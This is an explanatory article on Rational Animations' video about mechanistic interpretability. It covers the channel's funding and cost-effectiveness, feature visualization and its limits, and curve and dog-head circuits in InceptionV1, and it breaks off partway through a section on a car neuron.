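# "What Do Neural Networks Really Learn?": Rational Animations' 2024 video on reading the inside of an AI model

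## The video, its makers and the kind of network it explains

A neural network is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from training. Its designers choose how many layers it has and which units pass numbers to which. A training procedure then adjusts the weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit excites or inhibits another, until the network's answers fit the examples. The people who trained a network may be unable to explain how it works, even when it is very good at its task. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms encoded in a trained network's weights, roughly as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to readable code.

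*What Do Neural Networks Really Learn?* is an animated introduction, for a general audience, to research on what happens inside AI models. The YouTube channel Rational Animations released it on 14 June 2024. It runs for about 17 and a half minutes. Arthur Frost wrote the script. *Rational Animations' intro to mechanistic interpretability* (Writer, 2024), by the channel's head writer, who posts online as Writer, gives the full script and its main sources. These are the article "Feature Visualization" and the Circuits thread, a series of articles about the inside of one image classifier. Both appeared in Distill, an online machine learning journal.

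Frost begins with a system from 2018 that researchers trained to estimate heart risk from photographs of the eye. It also learned to tell a person's sex, and nobody quite knows how. He says that models like this now influence hiring, healthcare and criminal justice, so people need to know how they reach their decisions, and that science has often understood large systems by studying their small parts. He then explains how an image-classifying network works and picks out one neuron (a unit that outputs a single number) that seems to respond to dogs. Pictures optimised to excite it suggest that it really responds to snouts. He also describes circuits, in which neurons for curves feed neurons for circles, and neurons for wheels and windows feed a neuron for cars. Some neurons are harder to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and cars. Frost closes by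 briefly covering newer work on language models and suggesting that this research might become a key tool for understanding why AI systems decide as they do.

### Rational Animations and its funding

Writer started the channel with his girlfriend in February 2021 and introduced it to the Effective Altruism Forum that spring. He wanted to make animated videos about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and about rationality, the interest in clear reasoning that the forum LessWrong grew up around. Early videos covered Bitcoin, the halo effect and the planning fallacy. His forum announcement did not mention AI. By April 2025, the channel's description, reproduced in vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* (2025), described a remote team of about 40 people with a particular focus on AI safety and alignment. Writer's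 videos that year included ones on how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves and on how misaligned AI could lead to human extinction.

Rational Animations is now a US nonprofit. Its president, Emanuele Ascani, says he co-founded it with Michela Biancini, his partner since 2016. In a notice seeking new board members, he wrote that all three directors were also employees, which he called "not ideal", and that he wanted at least two independent directors.

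The channel's first grant came in April 2021 from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund and paid for costs including the animator's equipment and six months of salary. After that, the main backer was Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with a programme on global catastrophic risks. It first gave two grants totalling $285,000, then added $1,000,000 in 2023.

For the third round, in February 2024, Open Philanthropy originally announced €2,740,000, about $2.98 million, over two years. Good Ventures, the foundation whose money Open Philanthropy helps to direct, lists €1,370,000, about $1.5 million, in *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)*, and notes that the amount changed in January 2025. The new amount is exactly half the original in euros, which would fit a two-year grant that lost its second year, though neither organisation gives a reason. The revised figure is safer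 to use, and it brings the total for the three rounds to about $2.78 million.

The stated purpose of these grants is to enlarge the community of people working on global catastrophic risks. So the video is outreach as well as teaching, which is a good reason to check its claims about safety separately from its claims about neurons.

Ascani gives 450,000 subscribers and 32 million views for the whole channel, up from the 351,000 and 22.9 million that vidIQ recorded in April 2025. A good part of those views went to videos unrelated to AI. The account dates from 2011, and Writer kept some of his teenage uploads on it, including a clip of Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical simulation. OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis* from August 2026 lists 5.5 million views for that clip, about one in six of the channel's 34.2 million. The script of the interpretability video drew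 little response on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it received 21 points and one comment, an automatic summary.

### What the channel gets for its money

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to put a number on what channels like this achieve. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

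Dividing by the money spent gives a channel's score. The first three terms estimate how long people watched; where a channel had not supplied its own data, the estimate assumes that viewers see 33 per cent of a video. Qa rates the audience, with a random person at 1 and more influential people higher. Qf rates how important the message is and how well it comes across, relative to the average video by Robert Miles, who has been explaining AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. Qm measures how far the rater agrees with the message, from −1 to 1.

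To estimate the cost, Abramovitch first added up the grants he found in public records, $2.785 million from Open Philanthropy and $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund, and added about ten per cent for donors he might have missed. Rational Animations then told him that its grants came to $4,395,132, of which Open Philanthropy's share is a little under two-thirds.

The channel came eighth of ten. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos and thought his own scores were far too low, objected the next day. He wrote that Rational Animations had more views than anyone else on the list and production as good as any, but its audience was rated 4 and Miles's 12. He thought people named Miles first mainly because Miles was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and shows his face on screen. Abramovitch replied that Rational Animations also came eighth on unweighted viewer-minutes per dollar, because it had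 spent more than all the other channels combined. He stood by Miles's 12 and thought it might be too low. He had asked about 50 people for their favourite AI safety YouTuber. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of Miles's videos. Most of the 50 were people he had run into over three days in San Francisco, and he granted that the sample leaned towards that city and towards AI safety.

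A rough calculation supports Abramovitch, at least on the ranking. If people watch a third of each video, vidIQ's figures of 22.9 million views and an average length of 11.4 minutes give about 86 million viewer-minutes, or 20 per dollar. This treats every video as equally popular. Abramovitch gave nearly every channel except Miles's a Qf of 0.5 or less. At that level, and with an audience rating of 4, Rational Animations cannot score much above 40, compared with the 150 to 300 that he and Chen found for good channels. Even with Miles's audience rating of 12, its maximum would be only about 120.

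Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, argued that if a video is meant to get people to act, one should count actions rather than minutes watched. His example was a video that Rational Animations made with ControlAI, a group that asks people to email their representatives about AI risk. The video drew 1.4 million views, but Trazzi believed it had produced far fewer emails than one by the much smaller channel Siliconversations, which was devoted entirely to the same request and produced more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. He based this on conversations with the two organisations and gave no count for the larger video.

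Emails would be an odd measure of an explainer about neurons, though, and watch time does not show whether anyone understood it. Martin Percy, a director of interactive films, commented on the estimate that without some test of what viewers learn, "you're just measuring views - not effectiveness". He has an interest here, since he makes films with such tests built in, but the formula supports his point. Qf, the only term related to comprehension, is a rater's opinion of the video, so a viewer who watches all 17 minutes and still cannot say what a filter does adds as much to the score as one who can.

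### From pixels to a label

The network in the video is InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google also called GoogLeNet. It was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labeled with 1,000 categories, including sandals, saxophones and sarongs. More than 100 of the categories are kinds of dog, 22 of them terriers, which partly explains why dogs turn up so often inside the network.

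InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, meaning that it repeats the same small calculation all over the image. The image comes in as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three, if it is in colour). The network takes a small patch, say three pixels by three, and multiplies each value by the weight at the matching place in a filter, which is a grid of weights of the same size. It adds up the products, adds one more number, the bias, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. Engineers call that last step a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For a 3×3 filter on a grey image the whole calculation is:

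activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉ + b)

Here the x's are the nine brightness values, the w's are the weights, b is the bias, and the activation is the number the neuron outputs.

Frost describes a filter with positive weights at the top and negative ones at the bottom. Suppose a 3×3 version has a top row of +1s, a middle row of 0s and a bottom row of −1s, with a bias of zero, and it is laid over a patch whose three rows have brightness 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The top row contributes 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, the middle row nothing, and the bottom row −3 × 0.1 = −0.3, for a total of 2.4. If the patch is turned upside down, the sum is 0.3 − 2.7 = −2.4, which the ReLU changes to 0. The filter therefore detects edges with light above dark, and the network needs another filter with the signs swapped to detect edges with dark above light.

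The bias works as a threshold. With a bias of −1, the same filter still responds to the strong edge but no longer to a faint one:

| Brightness of the rows, top to bottom | Weighted sum | Activation, bias 0 | Activation, bias −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | −2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Frost covers the ReLU in one sentence, but the network depends on it. A weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so without something like the ReLU between them, twenty layers could compute nothing more than a single layer could.

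Sliding the filter across the whole image produces a new grid of activations, called a channel. All the neurons in a channel share the same weights and differ only in which part of the image they process. The Circuits researchers counted each channel once, however many positions it covers, and put InceptionV1 at around 10,000 "unique" neurons. They considered that a lot, but few enough for a group of people to go through one by one.

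Each filter in a layer produces one channel, and a filter in the next layer reads all of these channels. With 64 channels to read, a 3×3 filter has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights, nine for each channel. Combining channels lets a later neuron respond to one kind of edge on the left together with another kind on the right. The later neuron also covers more of the picture, because a 3×3 patch of activations, each computed from a 3×3 patch of pixels, takes in 5×5 pixels. Pooling layers, which Frost leaves out, widen the view faster by shrinking the grid, keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. According to *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs*, an item in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, InceptionV1 gets from raw pixels to sophisticated boundary detection and basic shapes within its first five layers.

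InceptionV1 is also less uniform than the video makes it look. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the first Circuits article, explains that its later layers split into parallel branches. In some branches, a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at a single position without looking at the neighbours, first reduces the number of channels, and a 3×3 or 5×5 convolution is then applied to the remaining channels. To show the weights between two neurons, the article multiplies the two steps together into one grid. It acknowledges that this skips a ReLU, so the grids slightly simplify what the network computes.

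The last layer, in which every output depends on every input, gives one score for each of the 1,000 categories. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With only three categories and scores of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 84, 11 and 4 per cent, and the network's answer would be the first category.

An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights during training. It compares the network's answer with the correct label, works out whether a small increase in each weight would make the error larger or smaller, and moves the weight slightly in the better direction. It repeats this over a very large number of photographs. Anyone can print out the resulting weights, but you can't tell just from reading a list of 576 of them that the filter responds to snouts.

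### The research behind the script

Frost dates the effort to understand such filters to 2015, when Chris Olah and his team began their work. Olah was then at Google, where he helped produce the DeepDream pictures, photographs that a network had altered to exaggerate whatever it detected in them. "Feature Visualization" followed in 2017. The next spring, Olah (2018) wrote in *Understanding the inner workings of neural networks* that his group had been working on the problem "for several years", and that people still did not know exactly how a network decides whether a dog is a retriever or a beagle. Google and OpenAI then worked together on activation atlases, large maps of the features a network can represent. Carter (2019) announced them in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*.

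The 2015 date is right for the start of the programme, but the tracing of connections shown in the middle of the video came later, with the Circuits thread, when Olah was at OpenAI. Olah and colleagues open the thread with microscopes, cells and DNA as examples of a science changing because people could see smaller things. Frost's remarks about cells and atoms follow the same reasoning. Olah and colleagues call their main claims about neural networks speculative, and the thread as a whole was presented as early-stage, exploratory research.

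An anonymous commenter in an online discussion of *What Do Neural Networks Really Learn?* complained that the video mixes up vision models with generative ones. Frost does move between the two kinds without much warning. The commenter also claimed that "we know exactly why vision models do what they do", which is wrong. After spending thousands of hours on individual neurons, Olah and colleagues wrote that they had "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model".

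Frost also misdates the collection of Circuits articles, saying it came out in May 2020, "before even GPT-3". The first article is dated 10 March 2020, and the series continued for about another year, with *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) among the later additions. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper at the end of May 2020, after the first article but before most of the nine.

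## Finding out what one neuron responds to

Frost's snout neuron is in a channel deep in the middle of InceptionV1. He first looks at the photographs that activate the channel most, then at an image optimised to excite that single neuron, which shows a snout with another snout inside it. This is the usual way to start studying an unfamiliar neuron, but Frost skips details that affect how far the answer can be trusted.

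### Photographs from the dataset

Collecting dataset examples needs no special tools. You run every photograph through the network, record the neuron's activation for each, and sort the photographs by activation. Frost looks only at the top of the list. In *Feature Visualization*, the article behind this part of the script, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) say that a big advantage of dataset examples is being able to look across the whole spectrum of activations. If the snout neuron also responded to bears, but half as strongly, dogs could still fill the top of the list, and anyone who looked only there would miss the bears.

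A threshold also distorts the sample. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that when strong activations are rare, the images above a threshold tend to be just above it. A small change in the threshold can replace many of the examples and make the neuron seem to respond to something else. It is safer to take a few images from each part of the activation range, including some that barely activate the neuron.

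Even with a careful sample, it is hard to tell which feature a neuron responds to when several features usually appear together. A photograph of a dog's snout usually also shows eyes, ears and fur, and often grass. A neuron that responds only to snouts could have nearly the same top hundred images as one that responds only to dogs' eyes. Distinguishing them requires images that show one feature without the other, such as a snout with no eyes in the frame, rather than more photographs of the same kind. The dataset may have very few such images.

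### Following the gradient

Feature visualization gets around this by making the image from scratch. It starts from random noise and computes, for every pixel, how much the neuron's activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Those numbers together are the gradient. The program then moves the whole image a small step in that direction and repeats:

new image = old image + step size × gradient of the activation

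Training works the same way, except that it changes the weights and leaves the images alone.

The edge filter from the previous section, with +1s in the top row, 0s in the middle and −1s at the bottom, makes a small example. While its activation is above zero, the gradient is the filter's weights. Rows of brightness 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 give an activation of 0.3. One step of size 0.1 changes them to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and the activation rises to 0.9. After a few more steps the top row is white, the bottom row is black and the activation has reached its maximum of 3. The middle row never changes because its weights are zero, so it keeps whatever noise it started with. Parts of a finished visualization can also be left over from the starting noise in this way.

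For a neuron deep in the network, the program has to work the gradient back through all the layers in between, but the loop is the same. What changes the picture is the choice of what to maximise. If a(x, y) is the activation of a channel at position (x, y), the two usual objectives are:

- one neuron: maximise a(x, y) at a single chosen position
- whole channel: maximise the average of a(x, y) over all positions

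A single neuron responds to only part of the image. Pixels outside that part have no gradient, and pixels near its edge have little. With two layers of 3×3 filters, for instance, the centre pixel of the 5×5 patch affects the neuron through nine paths and a corner pixel through only one. That is why Frost's snout is clear in the middle and fuzzy around the outside. The channel objective fills the whole frame, usually with the same motif repeated, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used it for most of their images.

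One can also visualize an output category, by maximising either its score or its softmax probability. An optimiser can raise the probability just by lowering the other categories' scores, without adding evidence for the chosen category to the image. In the earlier softmax example, scores of 3, 1 and 0 gave the first category 84 per cent, and lowering the other two scores by 2 each raises that to about 98 per cent. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better pictures by maximising the score, though they suspected that the softmax might also just be hard to optimise through.

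### Why the plain method gives static

Running this loop on a real network produces what Frost calls a "weird cursed pile of static", which looks like nothing recognizable but makes the neuron respond very strongly. The same thing happens with adversarial examples, images altered in ways that people barely notice but that change a network's answer.

Frost says that nobody knows why the static looks the way it does. His source, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, also say they don't fully understand it, but they think that strided convolutions and pooling are an important part of the cause. A strided convolution moves its filter more than one pixel at a time. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two filter positions and the ones between fall under one. The gradient is therefore larger on alternate pixels, for reasons unrelated to what the neuron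 responds to. Max pooling adds to this unevenness because only the largest value in each neighbourhood passes a gradient back. Over thousands of steps, the unevenness builds up into a fine checkerboard.

One remedy, transformation robustness, is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before every step. A snout is still recognizable after these changes, but a checkerboard pattern no longer lines up with the network's stride, so the next step is likely to undo what the last one added.

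The other remedy is preconditioning, which changes the coordinates in which the optimiser works. Instead of adjusting pixels, the optimiser adjusts the strengths of waves, from broad to very fine, that add up to the image (the Fourier basis). Photographs have much more energy in broad waves than in fine ones, so the method rescales the coordinates until typical photographs vary equally along all of them. If a fine wave's scale is a tenth of a broad one's, plain gradient steps with an equal pull on both waves change the fine wave only a hundredth as much, because its coordinate moves a tenth as far and each unit of that movement changes the image a tenth as much. Fine patterns can still form if the gradient keeps pointing towards them, but they form slowly.

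Colour needs similar treatment, because the red, green and blue values in photographs mostly rise and fall together. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured those correlations in the training images and switched to three colour coordinates that vary independently.

In principle, preconditioning changes the optimiser's route without moving the peaks it can climb. Because there are many peaks, the route determines which one it reaches. The researchers could not tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the climb or also steers it towards more natural images.

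Frost wrongly credits this technique to "the original Circuits piece". The 2017 article described it in full more than two years before that. Mordvintsev had found earlier that evening out the frequencies in the gradient made a dramatic difference, and Olah then worked out that this amounted to using a different basis.

### The recipe

The settings from 2017 are specific enough to copy. Start from noise in the colour-decorrelated Fourier basis and take 2,560 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each number it adjusts, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step, before computing the gradient:

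1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Shift it at random by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

Other researchers have tried blurring the image as it develops, or penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. Both methods remove static but also weaken real edges. A stronger option is to have a second network, trained on photographs, generate the image. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear which parts come from the neuron and which from the generator.

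### Asking for several pictures at once

Plain optimisation tends to find one very strong example, which can be misleading. The simple visualisation of unit 143 in layer mixed4a, for instance, has two eyes and downward curves, so one might take the unit for a detector of the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimised several images together and rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but they all had a fur texture. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

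The reward for difference is the diversity term. For each image, the program builds a table G, called a Gram matrix, with one entry for every pair of channels i and j in a layer:

G(i, j) = sum over all positions of (activation of i × activation of j)

The entry is large when the two channels are active in the same places, wherever in the image those places are. Moving a patch of fur across the picture therefore hardly changes G, while swapping the fur for feathers does. The diversity term compares the tables for every pair of images a and b:

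diversity = − sum over all pairs of cos(Gₐ, G_b)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two tables have the same proportions. The optimiser maximises the expression above together with the activations. It produced four kinds of curve for one unit and several kinds of ball for another. For the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, which the next section covers, it produced images of each.

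Pushing the pictures to differ can add unrelated details, such as stray eyes, and may blend a football with a tennis ball instead of showing one of each. So the pictures have to be checked against the photographs, as they were with the spoon. For Frost's neuron, that would mean looking for snouts without dogs and dogs with their snouts hidden. He doesn't report doing this, so his snout detector is a good hypothesis supported by one picture.

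### Do the pictures help people?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed ten people reference images for a channel of InceptionV1, some that activate it strongly and some weakly, and asked which of two new photographs activates it more. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Participants were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic references made by the 2017 method, but they scored 92 per cent and answered faster with photographs as references. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline.

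The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, at 72 against 91 per cent. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants did not do significantly better on channels picked for their clear visualizations than on random ones, which counts against the suspicion that published examples are unusually flattering.

But people can pass this test for the wrong reason. Someone who thinks a snout channel detects dogs will still choose the right photograph nearly every time. The argument for synthetic images was that they isolate what makes a channel respond, and knowing that hardly helps on this test.

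In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people understand what causes a unit to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a 90×90-pixel square covered up. In one copy, the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced it least. People had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. For example, someone who knows that a unit responds to snouts should pick the copy with the snout showing.

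The researchers tested 323 crowd workers and two of themselves. The crowd workers scored about 67 per cent with synthetic references, 66 to 67 per cent with photographs or other kinds of reference, and 60 per cent with no references. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object scored 63 per cent. The synthetic references helped a little, but they showed no clear advantage over the other kinds on a task they were supposed to be good for. A square of fixed size is imprecise, as the researchers acknowledge, and one that covers a snout may well cover the eyes too. That may have hidden a small advantage, but I would not expect it to hide a large one.

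Reference photographs also beat synthetic images on networks other than InceptionV1. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks, using the easier task of choosing between two photographs. Reference photographs did better on every network where they compared the two kinds, and no newer network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. For two of the networks, they then made the task slightly harder by having people compare less extreme photographs, starting from the 99th percentile, instead of the most and least activating ones in the dataset. Scores fell close to chance with synthetic references and also dropped sharply with photographs, so people who had seen only a unit's strongest examples knew rather little about its ordinary behaviour.

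Even the good scores on the easy task should be discounted somewhat. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, reran it on two of the same networks with the strongly activating references replaced by images from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should have dropped to 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent on one network and 53.6 on the other, apparently by elimination, since the weakly activating references still showed them what the unit does *not* respond to. In one condition of Borowski's second experiment, people saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. They scored about 64 per cent with synthetic images and 73 with photographs, so the advantage of photographs does not depend on elimination.

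Colin and colleagues replaced the two-way choice with two new tasks. People either click on the place in a new photograph where they think a feature is active, or describe the feature in their own words. The 377 participants whose answers counted saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and heatmaps together, so we can't tell from the results what the synthetic image contributed. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Of the six networks tested, DINOv2 drew the highest confidence ratings but the lowest score for locating features. It scored 71, where chance is 50 and the best network reached 86.

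### Do the pictures show how the network handles photographs?

A visualization can be easy to read and still misrepresent the network. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) began *Don't trust your eyes* by showing that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations show almost anything. They altered InceptionV1 so that its output units produced pictures of their choosing, including the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In another network they made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same picture, with no loss of accuracy. Both tricks work because an image grown from noise affects a network very differently from a photograph. An auditor who relied on visualizations alone could miss what a dishonest developer had hidden. Nobody had tampered with the network in Frost's video, and the researchers present this part of their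 work mainly as a proof of concept.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested the ordinary, unaltered InceptionV1, which matters more here. If a visualization of a category shows what the network responds to in photographs of that category, the two should activate similar units as the network processes them. The researchers measured this similarity layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. Visualizations scored around 0 for the first two-thirds of the network, so a visualization of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

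They conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That goes somewhat beyond the experiment, which covered only output units, chosen because what they are supposed to detect is known. The method might work better or worse on a snout neuron in a middle layer. But the mismatch is hard to dismiss, because it appeared in layers that include the ones that supposedly detect parts of objects.

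At best, feature visualization finds the inputs where a unit's activation is highest and lowest. Suppose those activations are 10 and 0. Guessing 5 for every other image will never be off by more than 5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of reading the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error, because for any unit there is another possible unit with the same extremes and very different behaviour in between. They also prove that no such method can even guarantee to predict correctly whether a new image's activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest value. These results describe the worst case. A trained network may be much better behaved, and the proofs don't show how often the pictures mislead in practice.

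Defenders of the method can fairly answer that they never meant it to be used alone. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that by itself it "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and called it one building block among several. The later work on curve detectors used seven kinds of evidence, and visualization was only one of them. Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise using the pictures to come up with ideas, testing those ideas some other way, and always looking at dataset samples as well. This is a good defence of the research on curves, but a weaker one of the snout neuron example, for which Frost offers only a picture and some top-scoring photographs.

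### Newer ways of making the pictures

Since 2017, researchers have mostly tried to keep the images closer to real photographs. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced a method called MACO, which fixes the strength of each wave at a natural level and optimises only how the waves line up, known as their phase. Because their strength is fixed, the fine waves can't grow into static.

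*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches activations from real images instead of maximising the neuron's activation. The method collects image patches that strongly activate the neuron, records how activations in earlier layers are distributed for those patches, and optimises a new image until its activations have a similar distribution. A picture with twenty snouts would not match, because real patches rarely produce so many strong activations at once. The method also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the neuron, to keep out grass and other background.

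VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognize. When the researchers visualized the output categories of a network called ResNet50, a separate image-recognition model correctly classified 67 per cent of VITAL's pictures, 13 per cent of MACO's and 7 per cent of those made by the 2017 Fourier method. It correctly classified 69 per cent of real photographs. In a study of 58 people, VITAL also did best when participants described pictures without any hint of what they showed.

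The evidence for neurons inside the network, like Frost's, is weaker. For these neurons, participants rated how closely a visualization resembled the image patches that activate the neuron most, but VITAL builds its visualizations from the statistics of such patches. A high rating therefore shows that VITAL achieves the resemblance it aims for. Whether it has found the cause of the activation depends on how well the relevance weights work.

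Other methods use diffusion models, the kind of image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step. *DEXTER* (2025) learns a text prompt that makes such a generator produce realistic images with high activations. Zhou and colleagues object that a text prompt is a bottleneck, since a neuron may respond to something that words capture badly. They steer the generator with the activation itself, aiming for images that follow this distribution:

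q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(β × s(x))

Here p(x) is how common an image x is among natural images, s(x) is the activation it causes, and β sets how strongly the method favors high activation. At β = 0, the method would produce ordinary photographs. At β = 1, an activation higher by 2 multiplies an image's weight by about 7.4. There is no cut-off, so the result shifts smoothly as β changes. Zhou and colleagues prove that no other distribution with the same average activation stays closer to natural images.

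However, staying close to natural images can obscure what a neuron responds to, a problem the 2017 article had already pointed out for learned generators. A generator that has learned that snouts appear on dogs may draw the whole dog, so the picture doesn't show whether the snout alone would have activated the neuron.

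## Reading the connections between neurons, and neurons with several meanings

After the snout neuron, Frost turns to units that researchers had studied for months. The layer mixed3b contains ten neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each preferring a different orientation. Olah and colleagues tested them in seven ways and recommend the same tests for other features:

1. Optimise images to excite the neuron, and see whether they show curves.
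2. Look at photographs that activate it strongly, moderately and weakly.
3. Draw artificial curves, straight lines and corners, and measure the response to each.
4. Rotate a photograph that excites one detector, and check that the next detector takes over as the first one fades.
5. Read the weights that feed the neuron, and check that they add up to a way of detecting curves.
6. Find the later neurons that use its output, and check that they respond to things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
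7. Write a set of weights by hand that should detect curves, and compare the result with the original.

### How well one curve detector holds up

The researchers focused mostly on unit 3b:379. Its output is above zero in only 11 per cent of cases, and even then it is usually small. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves at least 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation. His groups matched the activations well. Images with clear curves had the strongest activations, and those with curves facing the wrong way had the most negative totals before the ReLU.

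Clear curves are rare in photographs, though, so they make up only a small fraction of the images that activate the neuron weakly. To judge whether those weak cases matter, the researchers weighted each activation by its size:

contribution to expected value = activation × how often the neuron outputs it

If a neuron outputs 1 on each of a hundred images and 200 on another, that one image accounts for two-thirds of its total output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of 3b:379's output.

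The researchers attributed much of the other 45 per cent to labelling errors. When they visualised what had driven the neuron on those images, they found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. They may be right, but they made these visualisations from the units that feed 3b:379, many of which respond to curves and lines themselves, so the visualisations aren't an independent check on whether a photograph contains a curve.

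Drawings give cleaner evidence, because the researcher controls what is in them. Simple drawn curves raised the activation of 3b:379 by as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset, and changes of colour or brightness made little difference. The neuron does detect curves, but not very robustly, since a barely visible change in orientation or curvature could move its activation by several standard deviations.

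Frost says that the detectors together pick up every orientation. That is roughly true, but when the researchers plotted the responses by angle, they found two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Neurons that respond to curves in two orientations partly fill these gaps.

### Reading the weights

The curve detectors in mixed3b get much of their input from simpler curve detectors one layer earlier, through a 5×5 filter, so the connection between one early detector and one later detector is a grid of 25 weights. When the two respond most strongly to the same orientation, the positive weights trace a curve across the grid, with zeros and small negative numbers around it. A short piece of curve at any point along that path raises the later neuron's activation. When the early detector responds most strongly to the opposite orientation, the weights along the path are negative.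 The whole pattern rotates with the later detector's orientation, so understanding one of these circuits is enough to understand most of the others.

Curves then combine into circles in the same way. Suppose a circle detector takes input from four curve detectors, one for each quarter of a circle, with a weight of +1 where a quarter belongs and −1 in the opposite corner. A circle scores 4. If you move each quarter to the opposite corner, the same four curves make a four-pointed star with sides that bend inwards. The star scores −4, which the ReLU turns into 0.

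The neurons in mixed3b don't take pixels as direct input. Edge filters feed simple line detectors, which feed better line detectors and early curve detectors, and these feed the final curve detectors. Frost's statement that the weights look like a "pixel-by-pixel curve detector" is therefore imprecise.

The hand-written version had to rebuild that whole chain. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small Python program that filled in about 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. Cammarata and colleagues compared the result with the real neurons and found that it approximated them on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations, but less well with varied colours and textures.

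This is the most demanding of the seven tests, because a wrong account of the weights probably wouldn't produce a working curve detector. It shows that the account is enough to explain curve detection, but not that the real neurons do nothing else. Olah and colleagues say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights.

### Dog heads facing left and right

The dog-head circuit spans four layers. InceptionV1 has one set of neurons for dog heads facing left and a mirrored set for heads facing right. The left-facing head neuron excites a neuron for a left-facing head with a neck and inhibits its right-facing counterpart. For a dog facing left, the weights are positive only where the head is to the left of the neck. Later neurons take input from both pathways and respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues call this step "unioning over cases".

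The researchers had expected something cruder. A network could form a neuron that responds to either direction just by adding up eyes, fur and snout wherever they appeared, and this one was not explicitly trained to keep left and right separate. They also note that some connections bypass the two pathways, so the diagram is a simplification.

If the diagram is right, removing one pathway should cause a particular kind of mistake. Olah reports that deleting the right-facing head-and-neck detector made the network misclassify animals facing right. This is better evidence than a plausible reading of the weights, because it confirms a prediction about which images the network would misclassify.

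It is still one circuit in a large network. Olah estimated that his group understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with coverage of around 80 per cent in the early layers. Coverage was much less complete in the later layers, which contain the neurons that respond to dogs and cars.

### Where the car goes next

A neuron in mixed4c responds to cars, and Frost presents it as a general-purpose car detector. Its weights are positive for windows at the top of its patch, a car body in the middle, and wheels at the bottom.

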